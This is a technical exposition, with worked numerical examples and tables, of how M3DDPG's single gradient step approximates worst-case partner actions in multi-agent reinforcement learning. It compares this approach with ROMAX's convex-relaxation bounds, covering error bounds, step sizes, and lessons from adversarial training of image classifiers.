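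MADDPG's target would be 1 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.75. The gradient has length 0.5, so the raw-gradient rule moves the partner's action by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. To first order, this lowers the critic's value by the length of the shift times the length of the gradient, or 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. M3DDPG's target is therefore 1 + 0.95 × 4.975 ≈ 5.726.

The fixed-length rule moves the action by 0.1, twice as far, and lowers the value by 0.05. The partner's action has length $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.632$, so the proportional rule moves it by about 0.063 and lowers the value by about 0.032.

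| Rule | Shifted partner action | Critic value, to first order | Critic target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (MADDPG) | (0.600, −0.200) | 5.000 | 5.750 |
| Raw gradient | (0.570, −0.160) | 4.975 | 5.726 |
| Fixed length | (0.540, −0.120) | 4.950 | 5.703 |
| Proportional | (0.562, −0.149) | 4.968 | 5.720 |

The algorithm computes the critic values by running the network again at the shifted action. These values match the table only if the critic is linear between the original and shifted actions.

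The raw-gradient rule has the mildest effect here only because the gradient is short. If the gradient were ten times longer, at (3, −4), the rule would move the partner's action by 0.5 and lower the critic's value by 2.5. The fixed-length shift would still be 0.1 and lower the value by 0.5.

These reductions are all tiny for a single update, but they accumulate because the target critic learned from earlier targets that already included a reduction. If the shift lowers the value by d at every future step of a long episode, the critic's value eventually falls by γd/(1 − γ), which is 19d for γ = 0.95. In the example, the fixed-length rule's 0.05 per step would add up to 0.95, almost a fifth of the original value of 5.

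### Choosing the step size

Setting α to zero turns M3DDPG back into MADDPG, whichever rule is used. Li and colleagues expect a larger α to make policies more robust but optimization harder. A small α keeps the linear approximation accurate, but the learned policy may be far from optimal under the minimax objective. A large α makes the approximation less accurate, and the agents may fail to learn good policies.

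In the M3DDPG experiments, α was chosen from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With the fixed-length rule, the target in the example is 5.703 at α = 0.1 and 5.7495 at α = 0.001. Even accumulated over a long episode, the reduction at α = 0.001 is less than 0.01, so the method is very close to MADDPG at that setting.

The paper doesn't specify which step rule produced its results, so its values of α are hard to reuse. The released M3DDPG code has separate rates for perturbing competitors and collaborators, but its documentation gives no default for either and doesn't connect them to a particular one of the three rules.

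The rates are separate because smaller perturbations of collaborators also helped. In covert communication, for instance, Bob can train against a large shift in Eve's actions and a small one in Alice's. A collaborator rate of zero leaves teammates' actions unchanged. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) reports that in fully cooperative settings, where every other agent is a teammate, a large perturbation prevented M3DDPG's policy from converging. It attributes this to M3DDPG perturbing every agent directly, which makes the task too hard.

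The same α also produces a stronger adversary in a game with more agents. *Cooperative and Competitive Biases* ran M3DDPG in predator-prey games with up to ten agents, using the settings that had worked best in earlier studies. Under the fixed-length rule, nine other agents that each shift by 0.1 produce a joint shift of length 0.3, because shifts in perpendicular directions combine by the Pythagorean theorem. If the learner's return is equally sensitive to all nine, the critic's value falls nine times as much as it would with one other agent.

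The released code adds M3DDPG, under the name "mmmaddpg", to OpenAI's MADDPG code, which offers only MADDPG and DDPG according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Users can choose a method separately for each side of a game. Both sides default to MADDPG, so the program trains no minimax agents unless the user selects M3DDPG for at least one side. The other defaults are 60,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a discount factor of 0.95, a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 1,024 samples and 64 units in each network layer.

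Several later papers use their own implementations of M3DDPG. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) does so because its experiments used PyTorch and the original code uses TensorFlow. It tuned the step size for each setting between 0.00001 and 0.01. This range excludes the largest value in the original search and extends down to one hundredth of the smallest.

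*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) adapts M3DDPG to a single critic network that outputs a value for every agent. It uses the raw-gradient rule with a step size of 0.001. In the critic target, it shifts all the agents' next actions together, including the learner's own, so the learner also trains against shifts in its own actions. In the actor update, it computes the shift at the stored joint action and only then inserts the learner's current choice. The adversary therefore reacts to the learner's past action. The original formula uses the learner's current choice, which suggests that the adversary should react to that instead. Results labelled "M3DDPG" in different papers can thus come from noticeably different adversaries.

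### Shifted actions outside the legal range

M3DDPG's equations and pseudocode don't keep a shifted action within the range an agent can use. Suppose each component of a force must lie between −1 and 1, and a partner chooses (0.98, −0.2). If the critic's gradient is (−0.3, 0.4), the fixed-length rule with α = 0.1 moves the partner's action to (1.04, −0.28), and the partner can't produce a first component of 1.04.

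The problem is more common when an action consists of weights on discrete options. A partner that is certain to hold still has the action (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). With a gradient of (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), the same rule gives (1, −0.06, −0.08, 0, 0). These weights no longer add up to 1, and the imagined adversary has done harm by giving two moves negative probabilities.

A perturbed action outside the valid range gives the learner little information about real opponents. The replay buffer contains only actions that agents could take, so the critic has to extrapolate to estimate the value of this one. If the estimate is too low, the learner trains against a threat that does not exist. Small steps exceed the range only slightly, so the problem is probably worst at α = 0.1 and when policies often choose actions at the edge of the range.

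The usual fix is to move each shifted action to the nearest legal one before passing it to the critic. For forces, this means clipping each component to [−1, 1], which turns (1.04, −0.28) into (1, −0.28). For weights on discrete options, it means finding the closest set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Guo and colleagues' pseudocode for M3DDPG has no such step either. The released code documents two minimax settings, which control only how strongly it perturbs competitors and collaborators.

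### What the shortcut saves

Li and colleagues say their technique adds one gradient computation to each update. To form a critic target, MADDPG runs the target critic once. M3DDPG runs it at the unshifted actions, backpropagates to get the gradients, and runs it again at the shifted actions. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the other agents and every sample in the batch. The actor update needs its own extra gradient because it uses the current critic and the stored actions.

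In predator-prey with three predators and one prey, this comes to eight extra gradient computations per round, two for each agent. With 20 descent steps per worst-case search, the algorithm would need 160. The 20 steps in each search would also have to run one after another, since each starts where the previous one ended. All of this extra computation happens during the updates.

An inner loop can be short, though. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes a single-agent method that searches for harmful changes to the agent's observations. One version takes five gradient steps per search, each a fifth of the allowed radius, and the radius grows gradually during training. A similar loop in M3DDPG would raise the number of gradient computations in predator-prey from eight to 40. It could also account for curvature in the critic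 that a single step would miss. Li and colleagues leave this trade-off between robustness and efficiency to future work, and suggest spending more computation on the inner minimization.

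## How far the gradient step falls short of the true worst case

A single gradient step is guaranteed to find the most harmful action only if the critic's gradient is constant over the range in which the other agents' actions may vary. Otherwise, the step can fall short by an amount that depends on how fast the gradient changes and how large that range is.

### The error bound for a smooth critic

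Take one sample from the batch, hold the learner's action fixed, and write $Q(b)$ for the critic's value when the other agents' joint action is $b$. Let $b_0$ be their usual action, $g = \nabla Q(b_0)$ the gradient there, and $\varepsilon$ the radius, so that $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$. Suppose the gradient is L-Lipschitz, which means that for any two joint actions

$$\lVert \nabla Q(b) - \nabla Q(b') \rVert \le L\, \lVert b - b' \rVert$$

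The constant L limits how sharply the critic can curve. On the way from $b_0$ to $b_0 + \delta$, the gradient differs from $g$ by at most L times the distance covered so far. Adding up those differences along the path gives

$$\big| Q(b_0 + \delta) - Q(b_0) - g \cdot \delta \big| \le \tfrac{L}{2} \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

The fixed-length step uses the whole radius and moves straight against the gradient, so $g \cdot \delta = -\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$ and Q falls by at least $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert - L\varepsilon^2/2$. No perturbation in the ball can make $g \cdot \delta$ lower than $-\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$, so none can lower Q by more than $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert + L\varepsilon^2/2$. The step therefore falls short of the true worst case by at most $L\varepsilon^2$, the difference between these two bounds.

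With the numbers from the earlier worked target, a gradient of length 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, the linear estimate of the reduction is 0.05. How far to trust it depends on L:

| L | Reduction the step guarantees | Largest possible reduction | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The negative entry means that the step might raise the critic's value. The step is certain to lower that value only if $\varepsilon$ is below $2\lVert g\rVert / L$, which is 0.05 in the last row.

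Halving the radius halves the linear estimate but cuts the bound on the shortfall to a quarter. This quantifies the trade-off Li and colleagues describe for the step size. At a radius of 0.001, even a critic with L = 20 has a shortfall of at most 4% of the linear estimate. But that estimate is only 0.0005, so the learner trains against an adversary that has almost no effect.

The bound doesn't apply to the raw-gradient rule, whose step may use only part of the radius. In the worked target, the step used half the radius, so it achieved only half of the possible reduction even on a linear critic.

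### Why ReLU critics break the assumption

Sun and colleagues assume a piecewise-linear ReLU critic. Two points on opposite sides of a boundary between linear pieces can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount, so no finite L satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the gradient.

If the critic is linear throughout the ball, the full-length gradient step reaches the true worst case. Otherwise, if the gradient anywhere in the ball differs from $g$ by at most D, the linear estimate for any allowed perturbation is off by at most Dε, so the step falls short of the worst case by at most 2Dε.

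This bound and the linear estimate both shrink in proportion to ε. For a gradient of length 0.5 and D = 0.5, the possible shortfall is twice the linear estimate at a radius of either 0.1 or 0.01. A smaller radius makes the step relatively more accurate only once the ball no longer reaches the crease. Smooth activation functions restore a finite L, but a smooth network can bend almost as sharply as a crease, making L too large to be useful.

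### A hill and a cliff

Suppose one partner has a single number b as its action, and the critic's value is

$$Q(b) = -(b - 0.5)^2$$

The partner's usual action is b = 0.4 and the radius is 0.3, so the partner can play anything from 0.1 to 0.7. The gradient of Q at 0.4 is 0.2. The raw step with α = 0.1 moves the partner by −0.02, to 0.38, which lowers Q from −0.01 to −0.0144, a reduction of 0.0044. The true worst case is b = 0.1, where Q is −0.16 and the reduction is 0.15, so the raw step achieves about 3% of the largest possible reduction.

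In this example, the gradient step went in the right direction but was too short. A fixed-length step of 0.3 reaches the worst case exactly, at b = 0.1, although the linear estimate of 0.06 for that step understates the damage by more than half. The actual error can be well below the upper bound of $L\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.18 for this critic.

Now add a cliff. Suppose the task fails quickly once the partner goes beyond 0.6, as when somebody pushes a load too hard and tips it over:

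$$Q(b) = -(b - 0.5)^2 - 5 \max(0,\, b - 0.6)$$

The worst action is now b = 0.7, but nothing has changed near b = 0.4, so the gradient there is still 0.2 and every step rule still moves the partner down.

| Partner's action | How the search gets there | Reduction without the cliff | Reduction with the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | Raw step, α = 0.1 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 0.10 | Fixed-length step of 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
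| 0.70 | Neither | 0.03 | 0.53 |

Neither tuning α nor taking more steps can fix this, because gradient descent from 0.4 runs down the left side of the hill and stops at 0.1. To find the cliff, a search has to start to the right of the peak at 0.5. A starting point drawn at random from the allowed range lies there one time in three, so keeping the best of five random starts finds the cliff with probability $1 - (2/3)^5$, or about 87%.

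Extra steps therefore let the search follow the slope as it changes, while extra starting points let it find harmful perturbations in directions that the local slope doesn't indicate.

### A teammate at its optimum

The gradient step has a particular problem with well-trained teammates. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes MADDPG for fully cooperative games with one critic for the whole team, where each actor follows the critic's gradient with respect to its own action. A teammate j stops changing its action once $\nabla_{a_j} Q$ reaches zero. M3DDPG uses this same gradient to shift the teammate's action, so the better the teammate has learned, the less information the gradient contains.

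Each agent in M3DDPG has its own critic, but when agents share a reward, their critics estimate nearly the same return. Each critic should therefore be almost flat around the teammate's action, apart from its own errors.

Suppose the remaining gradient has length 0.01. A raw step with α = 0.1 changes the teammate's action by 0.001 and lowers the critic's value by about 0.00001, so M3DDPG treats this teammate almost exactly as MADDPG does. The fixed-length rule still changes the action by 0.1, in a direction that may be mostly noise.

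Every direction leads downhill from a peak, so a random shift does some harm. How much depends on the shape of the peak. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the two components of the shift, and suppose that close to the peak

$$Q \approx Q_{\max} - 5\,\delta_1^2 - 0.05\,\delta_2^2$$

A shift of 0.1 along the first component lowers the Q-value by 0.05, while the same shift along the second lowers it by 0.0005, a hundred times less. If the direction is random, the average reduction is about half the worst case. With more dimensions and only one steep direction, the average is an even smaller fraction of the worst case.

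Repeated steps handle this case much better than a single step because the displacement in the steep direction can build up. Suppose the search starts 0.001 away from the peak in both components and takes raw steps with α = 0.1. Each step doubles the displacement in the steep direction and increases the other by only 1%. After seven steps, the displacement is about 0.128 in the steep direction, which is past the radius of 0.1, and still about 0.001 in the other.

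The problem is most severe in the critic's target. The actor update perturbs stored actions, which exploration noise has usually moved some distance from the peak, so the gradient there isn't zero. The raw step pushes the teammate's action further in the direction of the noise. If the curvature is 1 in every direction and α is 0.1, the step makes the noise only 10% larger, so the adversary is weak.

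An exception is a teammate whose best action is at the edge of its legal range. For example, a teammate that should push with full force has an action of 1, and the critic's slope there can still be steep because the teammate cannot push harder. The gradient step reduces the action below 1, which is the harmful direction.

In a zero-sum game, the gradient is also close to zero at a well-trained opponent's action, but this is because the action already nearly minimizes the learner's critic. No small change to it would hurt the learner much more, so a tiny raw gradient step is roughly correct. The gradient's length alone does not distinguish this opponent from a teammate whose small mistake could do great damage.

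### Shifting several agents at once

The linear estimate has a separate term for each of the other agents, so it leaves out any effect that depends on how their shifts combine. The error bound also grows in proportion to the number of these agents. If m agents can each shift by ε, their joint shift can have length $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$, and the bound on the shortfall becomes $Lm\varepsilon^2$.

For example, suppose two teammates push a box side by side. Pushing harder helps a little, but the box veers off course if they push unequally. Write $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the changes in their pushes, each between −0.3 and 0.3, and let

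$$Q(b_1, b_2) = 0.1\,(b_1 + b_2) - (b_1 - b_2)^2$$

At the starting point, where both changes are zero, the gradient is 0.1 for each teammate. The fixed-length rule therefore makes both push 0.3 less hard, which lowers Q by 0.06. In the worst case, one teammate pushes harder and the other less hard, which lowers Q by 0.36, six times as much.

An exact search for each teammate separately would lead to the same mistake. If only one teammate changes its push, easing off hurts the team by 0.12 and pushing harder hurts it by 0.06, so the search would choose easing off for each of them. But when both ease off, the box goes straight again and most of the harm disappears.

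*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) defines a measure of this effect for attacks on agents that must stay within safety limits. The measure is the change in the critic's value when several agents' actions shift together, minus the sum of the changes when each shifts alone. For the box, measured as harm to the team, it is 0.06 − 0.24 = −0.18 when both teammates ease off and 0.36 − 0.18 = +0.18 when they push in opposite directions. Under the linear approximation, the measure is zero in both cases.

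In the box example, taking more gradient steps from the same starting point wouldn't reach the worst case. The two gradients stay equal at every step, so the teammates always ease off together. If the search starts with a small random offset, the difference between their pushes grows at each step, and the search can reach the worst case.

A similar effect can arise in physical deception, where the team's reward depends on the distance between the target and the *nearer* teammate. Moving the farther teammate slightly has no immediate effect on that distance, so this part of the reward does not cause the gradient step to move that teammate. But if both teammates drift away, the target is left uncovered.

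### Maximizing an upper bound

If the gradient step stays within the set of allowed actions, the critic's value at the resulting actions cannot be lower than its minimum over that set. M3DDPG therefore trains each agent on an upper bound on its worst-case value. Sun and colleagues object that raising this bound doesn't necessarily raise the worst-case value, since a much more harmful perturbation can still exist.

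The cliff shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the learner can buy a safety margin a, which moves the cliff from 0.6 to 0.6 + a and costs one unit of return per unit of margin:

$$Q(a, b) = -(b - 0.5)^2 - 5 \max(0,\, b - 0.6 - a) - a$$

The partner again starts at 0.4, and a fixed-length step of 0.3 moves it to 0.1, well away from the cliff.

| Margin a | Value at b = 0.1, where the step lands | Value at b = 0.7 | True worst case |
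|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.160 | −0.540 | −0.540 |
| 0.076 | −0.236 | −0.236 | −0.236 |

At b = 0.1, the margin only lowers the step's result, so training on that result drives a to zero. But the true worst case is best at a = 0.076, where the two ends of the range are equally bad. The step's result, an upper bound on the true worst case, ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so an agent that maximizes it ends up with the worse guarantee. The agent's training objective also gives a worst case of −0.16, while the true value is −0.54.

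The actor update uses the critic's slope with respect to a, not its value directly, so this error gives the actor the wrong slope. The slope is +4 at b = 0.7, with no margin, and −1 at b = 0.1. A search that finds the wrong harmful action can therefore reverse the direction of learning.

A lower bound on the worst-case return doesn't have this defect, because raising it raises the guaranteed return. Sun and colleagues give this reason for replacing the gradient step with a convex relaxation. A lower bound never overstates how safe a policy is, but it can be so loose that it ranks policies badly.

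This optimism also affects the critic's targets. Suppose training converges and the step misses the critic's minimum by at most s at every state. Over a long episode, these errors add up like the reductions in the earlier worked target. With γ = 0.95, the learned values can exceed the true worst-case values by up to 19s, so a shortfall of 0.01 per step could become an overestimate of 0.19.

The gradient step also gives less reason to expect training to converge. The convergence proof of Tessler and colleagues works for the exact recursion because critics that are close everywhere also have close minima. Their values after a gradient step need not be close, so two nearly identical critics can produce very different targets. In the cliff example, if the partner's action is exactly at the peak, b = 0.5, a negligible tilt in the critic decides whether a step of 0.3 ends at 0.2, where Q is −0.09,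 or at 0.8, where Q is a whole unit lower, at −1.09.

### The record of single-step training in image classifiers

Li and colleagues adapted a technique used earlier in image classification, where some of the results were discouraging. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full radius in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and moves the image back into the allowed region whenever it leaves. Training on FGSM images is much faster because each image needs only one step.

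Single-step adversarial training can also fail abruptly. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the classifier's accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs, or passes through the training data, while its accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. A developer who tests only with FGSM, the single-step attack used in training, would therefore see an improvement just as the classifier loses its protection against PGD. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes the single-step update as inadequate for finding effective attack points.

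How well a single gradient step works depends heavily on the perturbation radius. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared single-step FGSM with seven-step PGD for adapting pretrained classifiers to new tasks. At ε = 16 on a 0–255 pixel scale, FGSM training overfitted catastrophically, and its accuracy was 6.3% lower than PGD's on ordinary images and 10.0% lower on attacked ones. The paper cites earlier work in which training from scratch already had problems at ε = 7, so starting from a pretrained network helps.

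There are some warning signs before the failure. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found images for which the search for a higher loss had produced a lower one. A few of these "abnormal" examples appeared before the collapse, when the classifier was only slightly distorted, and a penalty that discouraged them prevented the collapse. They correspond to the negative entry in the first table, where the critic curves so sharply that the step can move its value the wrong way.

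Recording the same warning sign in M3DDPG would take almost no extra computation, since the algorithm already runs the target critic at both the original and the shifted actions. If the shifted actions have the *higher* value in a sample, the imagined adversary has helped the learner.

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent the collapse. SORA credits Wong and colleagues (2020) with showing that a random starting point can prevent it, and de Jorge and colleagues (2022) with increasing the noise and no longer clipping the result. Other methods adapt the step size during training. Still others add a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each image, so that a single step stays accurate. This penalty reduces L or D in the error bound. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* still counts catastrophic overfitting as a risk for many of the fast methods, so these remedies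 have not fully solved the problem.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a newer explanation of catastrophic overfitting. It treats the collapse as a kind of backdoor, a hidden response that a particular pattern in the input triggers. On this account, the classifier overfits to the attack's pattern as a trigger rather than becoming insensitive to small changes in general.

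It is unclear how much of this carries over to M3DDPG. In adversarial training, the same classifier supplies the gradient for the attack and learns to resist it, so it can learn a loss surface on which the attack fails. In M3DDPG, the critic supplies the gradient and the actor learns to resist the shift. The critic also has to fit the rewards the agents received, which leaves less room for training to distort it in ways that merely defeat the step. An actor could still drift towards situations where the step is weak, as in the safety margin example.

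The local-linearity remedy also suits critics less well than image classifiers. Many different functions classify a set of images correctly, so a penalty can favour a smoother one with little loss of accuracy. A critic has to match particular returns, and some of these change abruptly with small changes in action, such as those that depend on a collision. Smoothing out these changes makes the gradient step a more accurate approximation of the critic's worst case, but it also makes the critic's estimates of the game's returns less accurate.

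Random starts look like the easiest remedy to borrow from work on images. A particle agent's action has only a few components, compared with an image's thousands of pixels, so a few starting points cover much more of the space.

### Evidence from trained multi-agent systems

Zhu and colleagues come closest to a comparison of one step with many in a multi-agent system. Their attack uses a critic's gradient to choose harmful actions for two agents in a team, then alters those agents' observations so that their policies produce actions close to the chosen ones. They varied the number of gradient steps on the actions and measured the safety cost over an episode, where a higher cost means a more damaging attack:

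| Victim algorithm | Critic guiding the attack | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCMASAC | Safety cost | 18.3 ± 9.6 | 19.5 ± 10.6 | 20.9 ± 11.2 |
| WCMASAC | Reward | 14.5 ± 8.4 | 15.1 ± 9.5 | 15.4 ± 8.8 |
| MACPO | Safety cost | 119.4 ± 40.9 | 126.4 ± 40.8 | 125.7 ± 41.4 |
| MACPO | Reward | 103.9 ± 26.2 | 107.7 ± 29.8 | 109.4 ± 28.0 |

Ten steps did more damage than one in every row, but by only 5% to 14%, well within the spread. This is weak evidence that one step finds most of the possible harm, because the settings with more action steps also used more steps for the parts of the attack that anticipate the unaffected agents' responses and alter the observations. And since the observations can change only slightly, the policies may not have produced the more harmful actions even when the search found them.

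Ahmed (2026) tested the effect of restarts in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*. Four agents with a shared policy had to reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid while an attacker altered their observations. Each search for an attack took ten gradient steps from a random starting point. Reporting the lowest success rate from five starting points, instead of the rate from a single search, reduced success by a further 3 to 8 percentage points. With five starts, an unprotected policy still succeeded 72.5% of the time at a radius of 0.20 and 42.5% at 0.30.

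So restarts mattered, but they did not change the ranking of the three policies in the test. The paper's introduction attributes a fall in success from 95.8% to 2.5% to a single full-size step at a radius of 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with the other results because it would make one step far more damaging than five searches of ten steps each. The 2.5% may belong to another of the 21 attack settings, or the single step may have been stronger. The single step could be stronger because both methods try to change each agent's chosen action, and the perturbation that does this best isn't necessarily the one that most disrupts the team.

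Both experiments attack observations. Guo and colleagues shifted actions directly, in a version of predator-prey where the predators are the team. A 20-step search with a radius of 0.05, applied to all three predators, reduced the average reward of MADDPG agents from 134.59 to 129.74, while random shifts of the same size reduced it to 133.09. The same search reduced the average reward of agents trained with their version of M3DDPG from 136.30 to 129.45.

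The rewards had a standard deviation of about 70. If that is the spread between episodes and the 2,500 episodes per setting were independent, each average has a standard error of about 1.4. In that case, the search probably did harm both kinds of agent, but the difference between their losses could easily be due to chance. Guo and colleagues didn't run a one-step version, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the other 19 steps.

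In the same paper, Guo and colleagues tested an attack that altered both observations and actions. The search either followed the critic's value or ignored it and moved the actions as far as possible from the original ones. Ignoring the critic did more damage in 10 of 15 settings. They attribute this result to poorly trained critics, whose gradients are unreliable. A critic that is flat around a well-trained teammate's action would have the same effect, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

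No one appears to have published a measurement of this shortfall on trained multi-agent critics. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that M3DDPG explores only locally worst situations, which may be inadequate when opponents' strategies differ drastically from those in training, but they don't estimate the size of the shortfall. Sun and colleagues compare the returns of trained agents, which depend on much more than the quality of the inner search. They rule out repeated gradient steps as computationally prohibitive without reporting what those steps would have found.

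The measurement would take little compute, since it needs only a frozen critic and no further training. With one partner whose action has two components, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 covers a ball of radius 0.1 with a little over 300 points. Two such partners give about 100,000 combinations, which a small critic network can evaluate in a few batches. Comparing the lowest value on the grid with the value after one gradient step, over a few thousand stored samples, would give the typical shortfall. Repeating the comparison during training would also show whether the step becomes less effective as teammates improve.

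## How ROMAX bounds the worst case by convex relaxation

A gradient step can only find values at or above the critic's true minimum. ROMAX instead computes a lower bound on that minimum by minimizing a relaxed critic, a convex function that never exceeds the real one. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its global minimum, so the relaxed critic's lowest value is easy to find. The bound can be loose, and the difference between the true critic's minimum and the relaxed critic's minimum is called the relaxation gap.

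Sun and colleagues use a bound because finding the exact output range of a neural network is NP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of known exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

A ReLU unit takes an input z and outputs h = max(0, z). Everything else in a ReLU critic is linear, so these bends are the only obstacle to minimizing it. For one sample from the batch, the observations and the learner's action stay fixed. The other agents' joint action b can be anywhere in a ball of radius ε around the actions their current policies choose. The relaxation then takes three steps:

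1. For each hidden unit, find numbers l and u such that its input z stays between l and u for every allowed b.
2. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on, so set h = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off, so set h = 0. If the input can change sign, drop the equation h = max(0, z) and require only three inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

3. Minimize the critic's output over every allowed b and every value of h that satisfies these conditions.

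The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The real ReLU runs along its two lower edges, while a relaxed unit may take any value inside. The relaxed problem therefore contains everything the real network can do, along with some combinations that it can't, and its minimum can only be lower:

$$\min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \bar{Q}_i(x, a_i, b) \;\le\; \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} Q_i(x, a_i, b)$$

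Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the ball and $\bar{Q}_i$ is the relaxed critic. Sun and colleagues don't specify the ball's shape. If it limits each component of the actions separately, which makes it a box, all the constraints are linear and the problem is a linear program. With a round ball, the problem is still convex but requires a different solver. Their formulas apply the triangle's upper edge to every unit, which produces contradictory constraints for units that are always on or always off. Those units therefore need the separate rule in step 2.

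The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where it reaches −lu/(u − l) above the real ReLU. That height is 0.48 for an input between −1.2 and 0.8, and 0.048 if both bounds are divided by ten. A smaller radius thus shrinks each triangle and leaves fewer units that can change sign.

### A worked example with two hidden units

Suppose one partner's action is a single number b and the critic is

$$Q(b) = -\mathrm{relu}(b) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(b - 0.5)$$

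The partner's policy chooses b = −0.2 and the radius is 1, so b can range from −1.2 to 0.8. In this range, the critic's value is 0 until b = 0, falls to its true minimum of −0.5 at b = 0.5, and rises to −0.2 at b = 0.8.

At b = −0.2, both units are off and the gradient is zero. M3DDPG's raw-gradient step therefore has length zero and yields no decrease, giving a worst case of 0. Its fixed-length step is undefined because it divides zero by zero. Taking more gradient steps from the same point wouldn't help either.

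The linear program does better. The first unit's input ranges from −1.2 to 0.8, so the upper edge of its triangle is 0.4b + 0.48. The critic subtracts this unit's output, so the minimization pushes it up to that edge. The critic adds the second unit's output, so the minimization pushes it down to the two lower edges, where it equals the real ReLU. The relaxed critic is therefore

$$\bar{Q}(b) = -0.4\,b - 0.48 + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(b - 0.5)$$

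Its lowest value is −0.68, at b = 0.5, so the relaxation gap is 0.18. Here the relaxed critic also identifies the most harmful action, which a relaxation doesn't guarantee.

A cruder method bounds each unit's output separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.8 and the second's between 0 and 0.3, so the critic can't fall below −0.8 + 2 × 0 = −0.8. To reach that value, b would have to be 0.8 for the first unit and at most 0.5 for the second. The gap grows to 0.3 because interval bounds allow b to take different values for the two units.

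### What the implementation computes

The main text of the ROMAX paper uses the linear program, but the appendix describes a different calculation. Predator-prey would need 8,192 linear programs per round of training, with a batch of 1,024 samples and two updates for each of four agents. ROMAX instead uses auto_LiRPA, a software library that *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The library computes a bound layer by layer through the network using closed formulas, much as standard software computes gradients.

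ROMAX averages two bounds from this library. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes ranges of values forward through the network. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and bias b have centres c and half-widths r, the outputs have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives the ranges for the next layer. This calculation gave the −0.8 in the worked example.

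*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other bound, CROWN-IBP. It uses IBP only to find the range of each hidden unit's input. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU whose input can change sign with one straight line. Where the unit's output lowers the critic, the line is the triangle's upper edge. Where the output raises the critic, the line is h = αz, with the slope α set to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. (This α is not M3DDPG's step size.) The result is a linear function of b, and the signs of its coefficients determine where in a box it reaches its minimum.

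In the worked example, the second unit's input runs from −1.7 to 0.3, so its slope is 0 and the bound is −0.4b − 0.48. This is lowest at b = 0.8, where it equals −0.8, the same as the IBP bound. The linear program is tighter because it can use both lower edges of the triangle at once, while CROWN-IBP is limited to one line chosen in advance.

The implementation combines the bounds as

$$\bar{Q}_i = \beta\, \bar{Q}_{i,\mathrm{IBP}} + (1 - \beta)\, \bar{Q}_{i,\mathrm{CROWN\text{-}IBP}}$$

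The mixture is sound because an average of two lower bounds is a lower bound. On the worked example, the mixture gives −0.8 for every β, while the linear program that the paper describes gives −0.68.

The same comparison at a smaller radius looks quite different. Suppose the partner is at b = 0.45, where the critic's value is −0.45, and the radius is 0.1:

| Method | b = −0.2, radius 1 | b = 0.45, radius 0.1 |
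|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length gradient step | No direction (gradient is zero) | −0.45 |
| Raw gradient step, α = 0.1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| True minimum | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Linear program | −0.68 | −0.50 |
| CROWN-IBP | −0.80 | −0.55 |
| IBP | −0.80 | −0.55 |

In the right-hand column, both gradient steps overshoot the minimum and end at the same value they started from. That value is 0.05 above the true minimum, and the bounds that ROMAX computes are 0.05 below it. At a small radius, convex relaxation isn't automatically more accurate than a gradient step.

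### Why interval bounds can stay loose

With the reported minimum β of 0.9, the formula as written puts at least 90% of the weight on IBP, the cruder bound. Zhang and colleagues attach β to the CROWN-IBP bound instead, so if ROMAX's code kept their convention, at least 90% of the weight would be on CROWN-IBP.

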